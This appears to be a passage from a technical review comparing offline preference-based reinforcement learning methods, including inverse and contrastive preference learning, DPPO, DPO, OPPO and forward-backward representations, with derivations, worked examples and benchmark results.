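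On recordings of a simulated running robot that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, conservative Q-learning scored 91.9 with these crude rewards, about 86 with the true rewards, and only 43.1 with a fitted reward model. The 43.1 is probably due more to a poor reward model than to a weakness of the approach, because implicit Q-learning with a fitted reward model scored 91.0 on the same benchmark in Tu and colleagues' comparison. On a harder dataset from the one-legged robot, the score was 32.0 with the crude rewards and 76.7 with the true ones.

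The shortcut also loses one of the main advantages of the two-stage method, the ability to learn from a large unlabelled archive, because it assigns no reward to steps outside the labelled segments. With a tenth of the labels, the score on the running robot fell from 91.9 to 64.8.

It may be more useful for showing how closely the methods are related. Ordinary reward-model training adjusts the rewards in proportion to how surprising each label was. An algorithm that fits its own reward model to the +1 and −1 labels adjusts them in the same direction, but without that weighting. If the preference loss were linear in the difference in return, the two updates would be identical up to a constant factor.

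Xu, Zhu and colleagues show that the same holds for inverse preference learning, which trains Q-values directly on the comparisons. Any set of Q-values implies a reward for each step, equal to Q(s, a) minus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Inverse preference learning adjusts the Q-values until these implied rewards explain the labels, so it still fits a reward, but without a separate reward model.

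## Training the policy directly on the comparisons

Other researchers regard the separate reward model as an unnecessary source of error, so they train the policy, or the Q-values it is derived from, directly on the preference labels.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Inverse Preference Learning* that a two-stage method may train four networks: a reward model, two value networks and a policy. Errors in the reward model pass into the Q-values and then into the policy. The reward model also adds settings, such as its size and training time, and checking them properly takes labels that could have been used for training.

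An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, object to having a reward model learn a reward for each step. The labels show which segment a person preferred, so predicting preferences is ordinary classification, but they don't give the correct reward for any single step. A reward model has to infer it from an assumption about how people add up what they see, and people may attend to one part of a segment and ignore the rest. When An and colleagues plotted predicted against true rewards for a simulated hopping robot, the two matched poorly.

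*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that the second stage, reinforcement learning, has problems too, because it is hard to keep stable with large networks and camera images. Researchers have therefore mostly used preferences on robots with compact state descriptions, or on language models where they treat a whole response as one decision. A policy that learned from preferences by classification alone would avoid this difficulty.

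### Inverse preference learning

Inverse preference learning, or IPL, removes the reward network but keeps the Q-values, which, as noted above, imply a reward for each step. For a fixed policy, this reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E averages over the possible next states.

Under a given policy, reward functions and sets of Q-values correspond one-to-one, so a network that stores the Q-values also determines the reward. For example, with γ = 0.9, a Q-value of 5 and an expected next value of 4, the implied reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4.

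The usual preference loss can now train Q. Suppose two-step segment A has implied rewards of 1.4 and 0.6, and segment B has 0.5 and 0.5. Their returns are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.73. If the person chose B, training changes the Q-values so that the implied rewards fit that choice better.

Fitting Q to the labels is not enough to produce a good policy, because the Q-values of a bad policy can fit them just as well. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the labels and raising V towards the value of the better recorded actions, using the update from an ordinary offline algorithm. The policy learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds V.

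Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, which causes trouble here as well. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 0.1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.99, and the labels do not prevent this upward drift. IPL adds a penalty on the squared implied rewards, which pulls them towards zero. Without the penalty, the score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4. However, the penalty sets the constant by convention, so the constant may be wrong when episodes differ in length.

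Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets, four from simulated walking and hopping robots and four from a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Each came with 100 or 500 human labels that Kim and colleagues had released with Preference Transformer, a reward model that takes the earlier steps of a segment into account. The averages over the eight datasets were:

| Method | Average score | Parameters |
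|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, as Kim and colleagues ran it | 67.6 | not given |
| Preference Transformer | 79.2 | 2.9 million |
| IPL | 79.2 | 0.28 million |
| Plain reward model, as Hejna and Sadigh ran it | 83.7 | 0.35 million |
| True rewards | 81.5 | not given |

All five used implicit Q-learning. IPL matched the far larger Preference Transformer, but a plain reward model did better than both once Hejna and Sadigh tuned it and trained it on random sub-sections of the labelled segments. Most of its lead over IPL came from a single dataset. The two plain reward models' scores differed by 16 points, which supports the complaint that such models are sensitive to how they are trained. It also means that a weak reward-model baseline can make a direct method look better than it is. IPL had a clearer advantage in consistency, with a standard deviation between runs that averaged 4.8, compared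 with 8.2 for the tuned reward model.

A test on five other robot-arm tasks compared policies trained with IPL and with a reward model, using different numbers of preference labels from a scripted teacher. With 500 labels, the reward-model policies succeeded 44.0% of the time on average and the IPL policies 40.7%. With 2,000 labels, IPL did better, at 55.1% against 46.3%, mainly because of two tasks on which the reward-model runs varied widely. With 4,000 labels, the averages were 62.6% for IPL and 60.3% for the reward model. Removing the reward network therefore did not help when labels were scarcest, where one might expect a badly fitted reward model to do the most harm.

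### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) also removes the Q-values and trains only the policy. To do this, it changes the assumption about what the labels mean.

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the difference in expected return between taking that action and following the policy from the same state. Hejna and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring a segment depends on its summed advantages under the best policy, A\*, instead of its return. The negative of this sum is called regret, so annotators are assumed to favour the segment with less regret. If a robot moves towards a goal in one clip and away from it in another, without reaching it in either, and only arrival earns a reward, both returns are zero and the usual model gives each clip an equal chance of being preferred. The summed advantages are higher for the clip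 in which the robot moves closer. Knox and colleagues had argued in 2022 that regret describes human judgments better than return does.

The rest of the derivation relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α), and the value of the state is

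V\*(s) = α log Σ exp(Q\*(s, a)/α)

with the sum running over all actions. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the probability of the action:

π\*(a | s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α)

Taking logarithms gives A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s). For example, if α = 1 and two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the value of the state is log(e + 1) = 1.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. The policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, whose logarithms are also −0.31 and −1.31.

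CPL replaces every advantage in the preference model with the log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded action:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic( α Σ_A γᵗ log π(a | s) − α Σ_B γᵗ log π(a | s) )

Eliminating rewards, Q-values and state values leaves a classifier that compares how likely the policy would have been to take the actions in each segment.

Suppose that α and γ are both 1 and the policy currently gives the recorded actions these probabilities:

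| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.51 − 0.69 = −1.20 |

The difference is −0.41, so the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.40. If the person chose A, the loss is −log 0.40 = 0.92. Training raises the log-probabilities of A's actions and lowers those of B's, each in proportion to 0.60, the predicted probability of preferring B. Once A's probabilities have risen to 0.6 and 0.5 and B's have fallen to 0.5 and 0.4, the predicted probability of preferring A is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. A full run repeats this over all the labelled pairs.

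The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so training cannot raise all their logarithms by the same constant. This prevents the upward drift that IPL needs a penalty to control. Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited labels, if people judge by regret.

That condition matters a great deal. In a deterministic environment, and without discounting, the two quantities are related by

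sum of advantages = return + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state)

Regret takes the starting position into account, but return does not. Suppose one clip shows a robot getting up skilfully from the floor and another shows a robot already running, a little clumsily. An annotator who judges by return may choose the runner. CPL would then make the skilful recovery less likely, although it was the right thing to do for a robot on the floor.

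### How CPL performed

Hejna and colleagues ran their main experiments on six simulated robot-arm tasks. The recordings came from partially trained policies with success rates from 16% to 60%. A scripted teacher compared 64-step segments by regret, using value estimates from another policy trained on the true reward until it succeeded every time.

Such labels did not obviously put the reward-model baseline at a disadvantage, since a reward equal to the optimal advantage has the same best policy as the true reward. But the teacher's labels already accounted for the long-term consequences of each action, which reinforcement learning would otherwise have to compute. To give the same labels, a human annotator would have to judge from a short clip how much closer the robot had come to success.

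With 20,000 segments and 10,000 labels, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy observed the state directly. With camera images, it performed about as well as learning a reward model and then applying implicit Q-learning. In another test, the teacher compared every possible pair of 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons. CPL then led on four tasks with camera images and tied on a fifth. People could not make that many comparisons one by one, but a complete ranking of the segments would determine them all.

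CPL also trained faster from images, taking 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, and needed 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million. Additional comparisons of the same segments improved CPL on all but one task, while the reward model sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues had tuned the reward model's training for 10,000 comparisons, and with many more, the model no longer fitted them well. As in the tests of PRC, the scores for all methods come from the best point in training.

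The results with human labels were less even. On four of Kim and colleagues' datasets, CPL averaged 84.8, compared with 80.1 for a plain reward model and 88.1 for Preference Transformer. On one hopping-robot dataset, CPL scored 109.1, well ahead of the reward model (88.6) and Preference Transformer (86.7). On one walking-robot dataset, it scored 48.3, far behind the reward model (71.6) and Preference Transformer (76.6). Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking-robot labels do not follow regret, because one person chose them using rules planned in advance.

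### Direct preference-based policy optimisation

DPPO, a method by An and colleagues, starts from the simpler idea that a good policy should act more like the preferred segment than the rejected one. It works in three steps.

1. Train a preference predictor on the labels. It takes two whole segments and outputs the probability that a person prefers one of them, without assigning a reward to any step.
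2. Draw many pairs of segments from the unlabelled recordings and let the predictor choose the winner of each.
3. Train the policy to be closer to the winners than to the losers.

The distance d between a policy and a segment is the average gap between the action the policy would take in each recorded state and the action on record. For a pair in which A won, the policy maximises

log [ exp(−d(A)) / (exp(−d(A)) + exp(−λ d(B))) ]

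With λ = 1, a policy at a distance of 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B has a fraction of 0.65. A policy at distances of 2.2 and 2.8 has the same fraction, so a policy could move far from both segments without lowering it. An and colleagues therefore choose a λ below 1. With λ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.55 for the nearby policy and 0.31 for the distant one.

This loss is almost the same as CPL's. If a policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to its chosen action, the log-probability of a recorded action is, up to scale and a constant, minus the squared distance between the recorded and chosen actions. In that case, CPL compares squared distances, while DPPO compares unsquared ones. CPL's proof assumes that people judge by regret, and DPPO has no comparable guarantee. DPPO can also make the same mistake with the robot on the floor, because it moves the policy away from the rejected segment's actions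 whatever the reason for the rejection.

When trained on the labels alone, the predictor's output could differ sharply between two clips from the same trajectory that overlapped almost completely. An and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the prediction near 0.5 for such pairs, since a person could hardly tell the clips apart.

They tested DPPO with 100 to 500 human labels per dataset. The baseline was Preference Transformer followed by implicit Q-learning:

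| Recordings | DPPO | Preference Transformer | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots (6 datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 82.7 |
| Robot hand turning a pen (2) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen (2) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 54.7 |

On the pen task, DPPO even beat the same offline algorithm trained on the true rewards. An and colleagues suggest that values are hard to learn when each action has 24 dimensions, as the hand's actions do. Another possible reason is that the recordings come from human demonstrations, which suit methods close to imitation. A pure decision transformer, which also imitates, outscored implicit Q-learning on a pen dataset in Tu and colleagues' tests. The pen averages are also imprecise, because the runs with true rewards had a standard deviation of about 37 points.

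On one hopping-robot dataset with 200 preference labels, the policy trained through the reward model learned to stand still. On two hopping-robot datasets, DPPO scored higher on average than the reward-model approach at every number of labels An and colleagues tried.

### Language models as the one-decision case

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models. In this setting, the state is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and the episode ends after one action.

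The aim is a high reward without straying too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. A coefficient β sets the cost of straying. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best policy for this aim:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

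r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the term with Z(x), and it cancels. The preference loss then needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the two responses. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the model in training gives them 0.03 and 0.008. Dividing the second model's probabilities by the reference model's gives ratios of 1.5 and 0.8. With β = 1, the predicted probability of preferring the first response is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.8) = 0.65. Training needs no newly generated responses, as *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, so DPO can work entirely from a fixed dataset.

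The 2023 papers by Hejna and co-workers on IPL and CPL both show that DPO is a special case of their methods. With only one decision, there is no next state, so the reward implied by IPL is Q. In CPL, the advantage is the reward minus the value of the prompt, and the value cancels because both responses share the prompt. Adding the reference model to either method gives the DPO loss.

Two robot segments usually start in different states and pass through different ones, so the values no longer cancel. IPL trains a network to estimate them, while CPL assumes that the annotator has already taken them into account. CPL can also use a reference policy, by replacing each log-probability with the logarithm of a ratio, as DPO does. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this version.

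### Using the unlabelled recordings

Critics often object that direct methods waste data. In its basic form, CPL learns only from labelled segments. If an archive holds a million steps and people have compared 100 pairs of 100-step segments, CPL can use at most 20,000 steps, or 2% of the archive, while a two-stage method can train on all of it.

This objection applies only partly to IPL, which uses the unlabelled steps to train its value network and to keep the implied rewards small. IPL can also stitch trajectories together. CPL and DPPO have no values to pass back, so they can combine actions from different recordings only if the comparisons already favour the right action where the recordings meet.

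An and colleagues respond with a preference predictor, which is trained on a few hundred labels and can then label as many pairs as the policy needs. Hejna and colleagues adopted it for their experiments with human labels. The predictor is itself a model fitted to scarce labels, which the direct methods set out to avoid. It is harder to exploit than a reward model, though, because it compares only recorded segments, so training cannot steer the policy towards new behaviour that the predictor overrates. The policy still learns from the predictor's mistakes, and DPPO treats predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally certain. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method models neither the predictor's confidence nor errors in the human labels.

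Later tests have been less favourable to the direct methods. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using only ten labelled pairs per task. Its proposed method, VOTP, uses a network pretrained on videos of human activity to find unlabelled segments that resemble the labelled ones, and assigns them matching preferences. It then fits an ordinary reward model to thousands of these inferred labels. The paper reports that VOTP outperformed IPL, CPL and DPPO. This shows that a reward model can work with very few labels, but not how much of the advantage came from the reward model, because VOTP also benefited from the video network. In addition, the scripted teacher judged segments by their true reward, which does not match CPL's assumption about how preferences arise.

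DPPO also had a lower average score than OPRL in each of the four groups of tasks that Yang, Hsu and colleagues tested with low-quality recordings, although OPRL's comparisons were actively selected. Training a policy to stay close to the preferred segments does little good if even those segments are poor.

### Actions nobody compared

Direct methods can also leave the policy's behaviour undetermined outside the labelled segments. Hejna and colleagues demonstrate this for CPL with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two actions and choose each equally often. The loss is lowest when these two have equal probabilities, so it cannot distinguish between the following policies:

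- 50% for each of the first two actions and 0% for the third
- 10% for each of the first two actions and 80% for the third

The second policy mostly takes an action that nobody has evaluated. With realistic numbers of states and actions, many such policies fit the labels equally well.

Their remedy, like DPPO's, is to give the rejected segment less weight. With α = 1 and a weight of 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training now favours recorded actions. This is a crude form of pessimism, because it favours every action in the labelled data, including those in rejected segments, and does not measure how uncertain each action's value is.

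The weighting does not directly train the policy in states that appear in no labelled segment. The policy's behaviour in those states depends on how the network generalises and on any earlier training to imitate the recordings. Hejna and colleagues found that such pretraining helped on some tasks and hurt on others. A reward model also has to generalise to unlabelled states, but a two-stage method can then use the recordings to learn what actions in those states lead to.

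### Recordings from several policies

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to CPL. The optimal advantage values each action as if the best policy took over immediately afterwards, but the recordings may come from many policies, most of them mediocre. If a good driver does well after turning left and a poor driver does badly after the same turn, the labels may seem to contradict each other. A learner that does not know who was driving can attribute the difference to chance events on the road.

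Cho and colleagues propose labelling each segment with the policy that produced it. An action's score then also depends on how far that policy's later behaviour departs from the best behaviour. They report significant improvements on simulated robot-arm tasks, including with recordings from a mixture of policies. The method is easiest to apply when the recordings come from known programs. With recordings of human drivers or physicians, someone would first have to estimate the policy behind each one.

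CPL's summed advantages already count a mistake within the segment at the step where it happens. The problem is more serious if annotators also imagine what the same driver would do after the clip ends.

### Whether the reward has really gone

All of these methods except DPPO still define a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that in CPL, the current policy is optimal for the reward function α log π(a | s). *PILAF* (2025) describes the reward in DPO as learned implicitly through the policy.

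Defenders of direct methods can accept this, because they object to the separate reward network and training stage. In CPL, the same network represents both the policy and the implied reward, so there is no second stage in which the policy can exploit errors in a reward model. But without regularisation, CPL can become overconfident, as a reward model can, by pushing the probability of a rejected action towards zero.

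IPL still optimises, in a sense, against its implied reward, since V rises towards the value of the better actions while Q adjusts to the labels. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that training is sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward, because the implied reward and the policy both change during training. They also prove that, under ideal conditions, IPL reaches the best policy for the same regularised reward that a separate model would learn from the labels. Removing the reward network can therefore save computation and avoid errors in fitting it, but it cannot resolve uncertainty that the labels leave about the reward.

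## Learning behaviours from unlabelled data and using comparisons to select one

Unlabelled recordings show what a robot can do and what its actions lead to, but they contain no information about what people want. A third group of methods uses them to learn a range of behaviours. Each behaviour corresponds to a short vector of numbers, and the preference labels are needed only to identify the right vector. Finding a vector of 50 numbers should take fewer comparisons than fitting a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

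### OPPO: searching among imitated behaviours

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPPO, an early method of this kind. OPPO trains two networks on the recorded trajectories. An encoder compresses each trajectory into a context vector z, and a policy π(a | s, z) takes z as an extra input and learns to reproduce that trajectory. This is called hindsight matching, because z describes behaviour that has already happened. If one recording shows a robot hopping quickly and another slowly, the policy can do either, depending on z.

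Unlike a decision transformer, OPPO needs neither rewards nor a target return. It uses the preference labels to search for the best context, z\*. For each labelled pair, it minimises

loss = max( d(z\*, z⁺) − d(z\*, z⁻) + m, 0 )

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the contexts of the preferred and rejected trajectories, d is the distance between two vectors, and m is a margin. With m = 0.5, a z\* at a distance of 1.0 from the preferred context and 1.2 from the rejected one has a loss of 0.3. Training then moves z\* towards the preferred context and away from the rejected one until the gap reaches 0.5. The same loss adjusts the encoder. Without that adjustment, the average score on three mixed-quality datasets fell from 66.8 to 61.4.

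On nine simulated-robot datasets, the policy scored an average of 79.7 with z\*, 64.7 with the context of the highest-return recording, and 49.9 with that of the lowest. Kang and colleagues conclude that OPPO generally behaves better than any trajectory in the data. The test doesn't quite show this, because the policy may have scored lower than the best recording itself when given that recording's context.

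These results used 50,000 labels from a scripted teacher. On three hopping-robot datasets, the average score fell from 94.4 to 84.7 with 1,000 labels and to 83.6 with 500. With human labels, OPPO averaged 92.2 on the eight datasets that Hejna and Sadigh used to test inverse preference learning, compared with 83.7 for their tuned reward model.

OPPO still learns by imitating whole trajectories, so if no recording comes close to the desired behaviour, there may be no context vector that produces it.

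### Generating better trajectories

In *Flow to Better*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) generate new trajectories to try to improve on the recorded ones. Their method uses the preference labels to learn a score for whole trajectories, then sorts the unlabelled trajectories by score into about 20 blocks. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to turn a trajectory from one block into one from the next better block. Applying the model repeatedly to the best recordings produces improved trajectories, which the policy then imitates.

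With 15 labels per dataset, this method averaged 85.5 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 79.5 for OPRL and 90.3 for implicit Q-learning with true rewards. On five robot-arm tasks with 30 labels, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 37% for OPRL and 61% for training with true rewards. Training took about 36 hours per locomotion dataset instead of three.

In practice, the score is a sum of numbers assigned to each step, so it has the same form as a reward model. But the method uses only the totals, in which errors on individual steps can cancel. On one running-robot dataset, predicted totals had a correlation of 0.98 with the true totals, while predicted rewards for individual steps had a correlation of only 0.68 with the true rewards.

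The generated trajectories were at most slightly better than the best recordings. On one hopping-robot dataset, their average return was 3,079, compared with 1,441 for the recordings they started from, but their highest return was 3,295, compared with 3,189 for those recordings. The method seems to help mainly by providing many more good examples to imitate.

### Predicting where a policy will go

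Yang and colleagues' FB-PbRL learns to predict which states each of many policies will visit, without relying on imitation. These predictions are enough to find good policies for many different rewards.

The central quantity is the successor measure, M(s, a, s′). It is the expected number of future visits to state s′, with later visits discounted, after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a robot in a house can turn left or right. If it turns left, the discounted visits are 2 to the hall, 7 to the kitchen and 1 to the garden. They add up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If each visit to the kitchen earns a reward of 1, turning left has a Q-value of 7. If only the garden earns a reward, the Q-value is 1. In general,

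Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

with the sum running over all states s′. The successor measure doesn't depend on the reward, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled data and add the reward later.

There are two difficulties. A table of visits between all pairs of states would be far too large, and the best policy changes with the reward, so one successor measure is not enough. Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, address both. A forward network F(s, a, z) and a backward network B(s′) each output a short list of numbers, 50 or 100 in FB-PbRL. The product F(s, a, z) · B(s′), found by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, predicts the visits to s′ relative to how common s′ is in the dataset. Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

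Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z, where z is the average of B(s′) r(s′) over the dataset

The task vector z therefore summarises the reward, and the corresponding policy chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

Pretraining works like Q-learning, but with visits in place of rewards. The visits predicted from a recorded step are trained to equal one visit to the state it led to, plus γ times the visits predicted from that state. Half of the task vectors used in pretraining are random, and the other half are B(s) for a recorded state s, the vector for the task of reaching s. After pretraining, the true rewards of a sample of steps are enough to compute a task vector z, and its policy can be run without further training.

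### From comparisons to a task vector

Without rewards, z has to come from the labels. One option is to fit a reward model to the labels and use its predictions. When Yang and colleagues tried this on a walking robot, the predicted rewards clustered near the middle of their range, and the resulting policies did much worse than with true rewards.

FB-PbRL instead assumes that the reward is linear in the backward representation, r(s) = B(s) · ψ, for some vector ψ. The return of a k-step segment is then k times B̄ · ψ, where B̄ is the average of B over the segment. Setting the Bradley–Terry model's temperature to k cancels the factor of k.

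A further condition makes ψ equal to z. The features in B must be orthonormal over the dataset, meaning that the square of each feature averages 1 and the product of any two different features averages 0. The preference model then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(z · B̄_A) / (exp(z · B̄_A) + exp(z · B̄_B))

For example, a robot might have two features. The first is +1 when it moves right and −1 when it moves left, and the second is +1 when it is fast and −1 when it is slow. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the features are orthonormal. If the current z is (1, 0.5), direction matters more than speed. In segment A, the robot always moves right and is fast half the time, so its average features are (1, 0) and its score is 1. In segment B, it is always fast and moves right half the time, so its average features are (0, 1) and its score is 0.5. The predicted probability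 that the person prefers A is 0.62. If the person chose B, training moves z away from (1, 0) and towards (0, 1), which gives speed more weight than before.

Yang and colleagues point out that this loss has the form of a contrastive loss like that of SimCLR, a method for learning image representations. SimCLR pulls the representations of two versions of an image together and pushes those of different images apart. Here, the loss moves z towards preferred segments and away from rejected ones.

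B(s) · z assigns a number to every state, so it is a reward model with 50 or 100 adjustable numbers, although they also describe the method as needing no reward model. While B stays fixed, the loss is convex in z, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks to the error left by pretraining, provided that the labelled pairs differ in every feature. If the robot moved at the same speed in every labelled segment, for example, no number of labels would determine the second entry of z.

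The implemented loss differs slightly because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A segment in which the robot moves right 60% of the time and one in which it always moves right may have averages of (0.2, 0) and (1, 0). These point in the same direction, so the two segments score equally well under the loss.

### Whether the reward is linear

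An extra penalty during pretraining keeps the features close to orthonormal, but the linearity condition is harder to guarantee. In the example above, suppose a person wants the robot to be fast when it moves right and slow when it moves left. A reward of 1 for these two combinations and 0 for the others gives z = (0, 0), which favours no behaviour. Using 50 features instead of two makes such failures less likely but cannot rule them out. In the experiments, B depends only on the state, so it cannot directly represent a preference about actions, such as using less force.

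Yang and colleagues tested the condition by fitting the true rewards of 16 tasks as linear functions of B. The mean squared errors ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058, which they take as strong support for the condition. But a small average error is weak evidence of a good fit when rewards are rare. If 4 steps in 10,000 have a reward of 1, predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of 0.0004. The task with the smallest error was the only one on which FB-PbRL later failed completely.

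*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same weakness when the rewards are known. A least-squares fit can be accurate for the many low-reward states but wrong for the few that matter. The paper's bound on the shortfall depends on the largest reward error multiplied by the change in which states the policy visits. Adding a loss that separates high-reward from low-reward states improved results on 18 of 20 control tasks. A preference loss may be less prone to this problem because it compares better behaviour with worse, but the experiments did not include preferences.

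### Why FB-PbRL adds fine-tuning

Pretraining prepares the networks for a wide range of tasks, so they may be inaccurate for any particular one. Yang and colleagues also found that the z selected using the labels could lie far from the representations of all the recorded segments.

Training therefore continues for each task. The forward and backward networks keep learning from the recordings, but always with the current z instead of random ones, and the policy also trains for that z. At the same time, the preference loss adjusts both z and B. This raised the score on a two-legged robot's walking task from 714 to 962.

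Fine-tuning B on the preference labels makes the method less simple, because the implied reward is again a neural network fitted to preferences and the search is no longer convex. However, B must still predict which states a policy will visit, which probably limits how much it can overfit the labels.

### Results on 16 control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on four tasks in each of four environments: three simulated robots and PointMass, in which a point moves through a maze of four rooms. An exploration algorithm that favours unfamiliar states generated 5,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps in each environment. A scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step segments per task. OPRL and CLARIFY could choose which pairs to compare. The scores below are average returns over five runs, out of a maximum of 1,000. "Search only" means FB-PbRL without fine-tuning.

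| Task | DPPO | OPPO | OPRL | CLARIFY | LiRE | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: run | 71 | 98 | 115 | 107 | 109 | 208 | 250 |
| Cheetah: run backward | 74 | 113 | 100 | 94 | 136 | 161 | 334 |
| Cheetah: walk | 285 | 258 | 445 | 447 | 419 | 666 | 920 |
| Cheetah: walk backward | 378 | 533 | 446 | 439 | 590 | 660 | 983 |
| Walker: walk | 218 | 220 | 215 | 214 | 199 | 714 | 962 |
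| Walker: stand | 403 | 413 | 437 | 423 | 395 | 678 | 980 |
| Walker: run | 92 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 89 | 283 | 504 |
| Walker: flip | 256 | 263 | 267 | 263 | 248 | 459 | 606 |
| Quadruped: run | 205 | 396 | 458 | 445 | 247 | 503 | 590 |
| Quadruped: walk | 194 | 399 | 421 | 351 | 284 | 606 | 944 |
| Quadruped: stand | 458 | 780 | 918 | 901 | 524 | 886 | 991 |
| Quadruped: jump | 379 | 703 | 728 | 715 | 460 | 658 | 862 |
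| PointMass: top left | 52 | 60 | 558 | 537 | 161 | 70 | 927 |
| PointMass: top right | 4 | 19 | 400 | 287 | 106 | 78 | 598 |
| PointMass: bottom left | 4 | 12 | 339 | 369 | 95 | 117 | 753 |
| PointMass: bottom right | 5 | 6 | 53 | 78 | 47 | 12 | 6 |

The full method scored highest on 15 of the 16 tasks and above 900 on seven. Searching for z without fine-tuning beat all five baselines on ten tasks but did badly in the maze.

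The exception was the bottom-right room of the maze. The point starts in the top-left room, and the recordings rarely reach the opposite corner. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to this gap in the data and to a lack of informative comparisons. The gap can't be the whole explanation, because plain forward-backward representations averaged 236 on this task when given true rewards, though results varied widely between runs.

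FB-PbRL also seems to need few labels. Cutting the number of labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered its score by only about 10% across the four Quadruped tasks. This test used a different set-up, in which all pairs came from 400 segments of 25 steps. Each segment therefore appeared in ten of the 2,000 comparisons on average, so many of those comparisons may have added little information.

### Results with human labels

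The tests with human labels were smaller, and the results were closer:

| Task | Labels | DPPO | LiRE | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, human demonstrations | 100 | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
| Turning a pen, imitated demonstrations | 100 | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Pressing a button (success rate, %) | 200 | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The button result is effectively a tie with LiRE, because the standard deviations were about 9 points. Choi and colleagues had also reported a much higher success rate for LiRE, 90.7%, on what appears to be the same task with the same number of labels.

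The pen results are hard to interpret. The human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, which is worse than chance. Yang and colleagues also had to add an imitation term and extra encoders because the ordinary version performed poorly on these tasks. The good scores may come more from imitating competent demonstrations than from the comparisons.

### How far the choice of data favours FB-PbRL

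Yang and colleagues avoided the popular D4RL datasets for the main comparison because offline algorithms can score well on them even with wrong rewards. But exploratory recordings suit forward-backward representations particularly well because they cover many states and actions, and a learner needs that coverage to predict which states many different policies will lead to. They are also the usual test data for these representations.

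The same data suit the baselines poorly, because DPPO and OPPO imitate recorded behaviour and the other three use implicit Q-learning, which trains its policy on recorded actions. On each Walker task, the scores of all five baselines lie within about 11% of one another, although the methods use the labels in very different ways. This suggests that something other than preference learning limited their scores. The comparison does not include a run of implicit Q-learning with the true rewards on these recordings, which would have helped to test this.

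One of Yang and colleagues' other experiments does help. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks using an ordinary reward model instead of the contrastive loss. The scores below are averages over each robot's four tasks:

| Robot | Best of the five baselines | Pretrained networks with a reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

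The pretrained networks with a reward model achieved about 70% of FB-PbRL's lead over the best baseline on Cheetah and Walker, and about 40% on Quadruped. Much of the advantage therefore comes from what the networks learned from unlabelled data, as expected with this approach. The contrastive loss added another 85 to 162 points.

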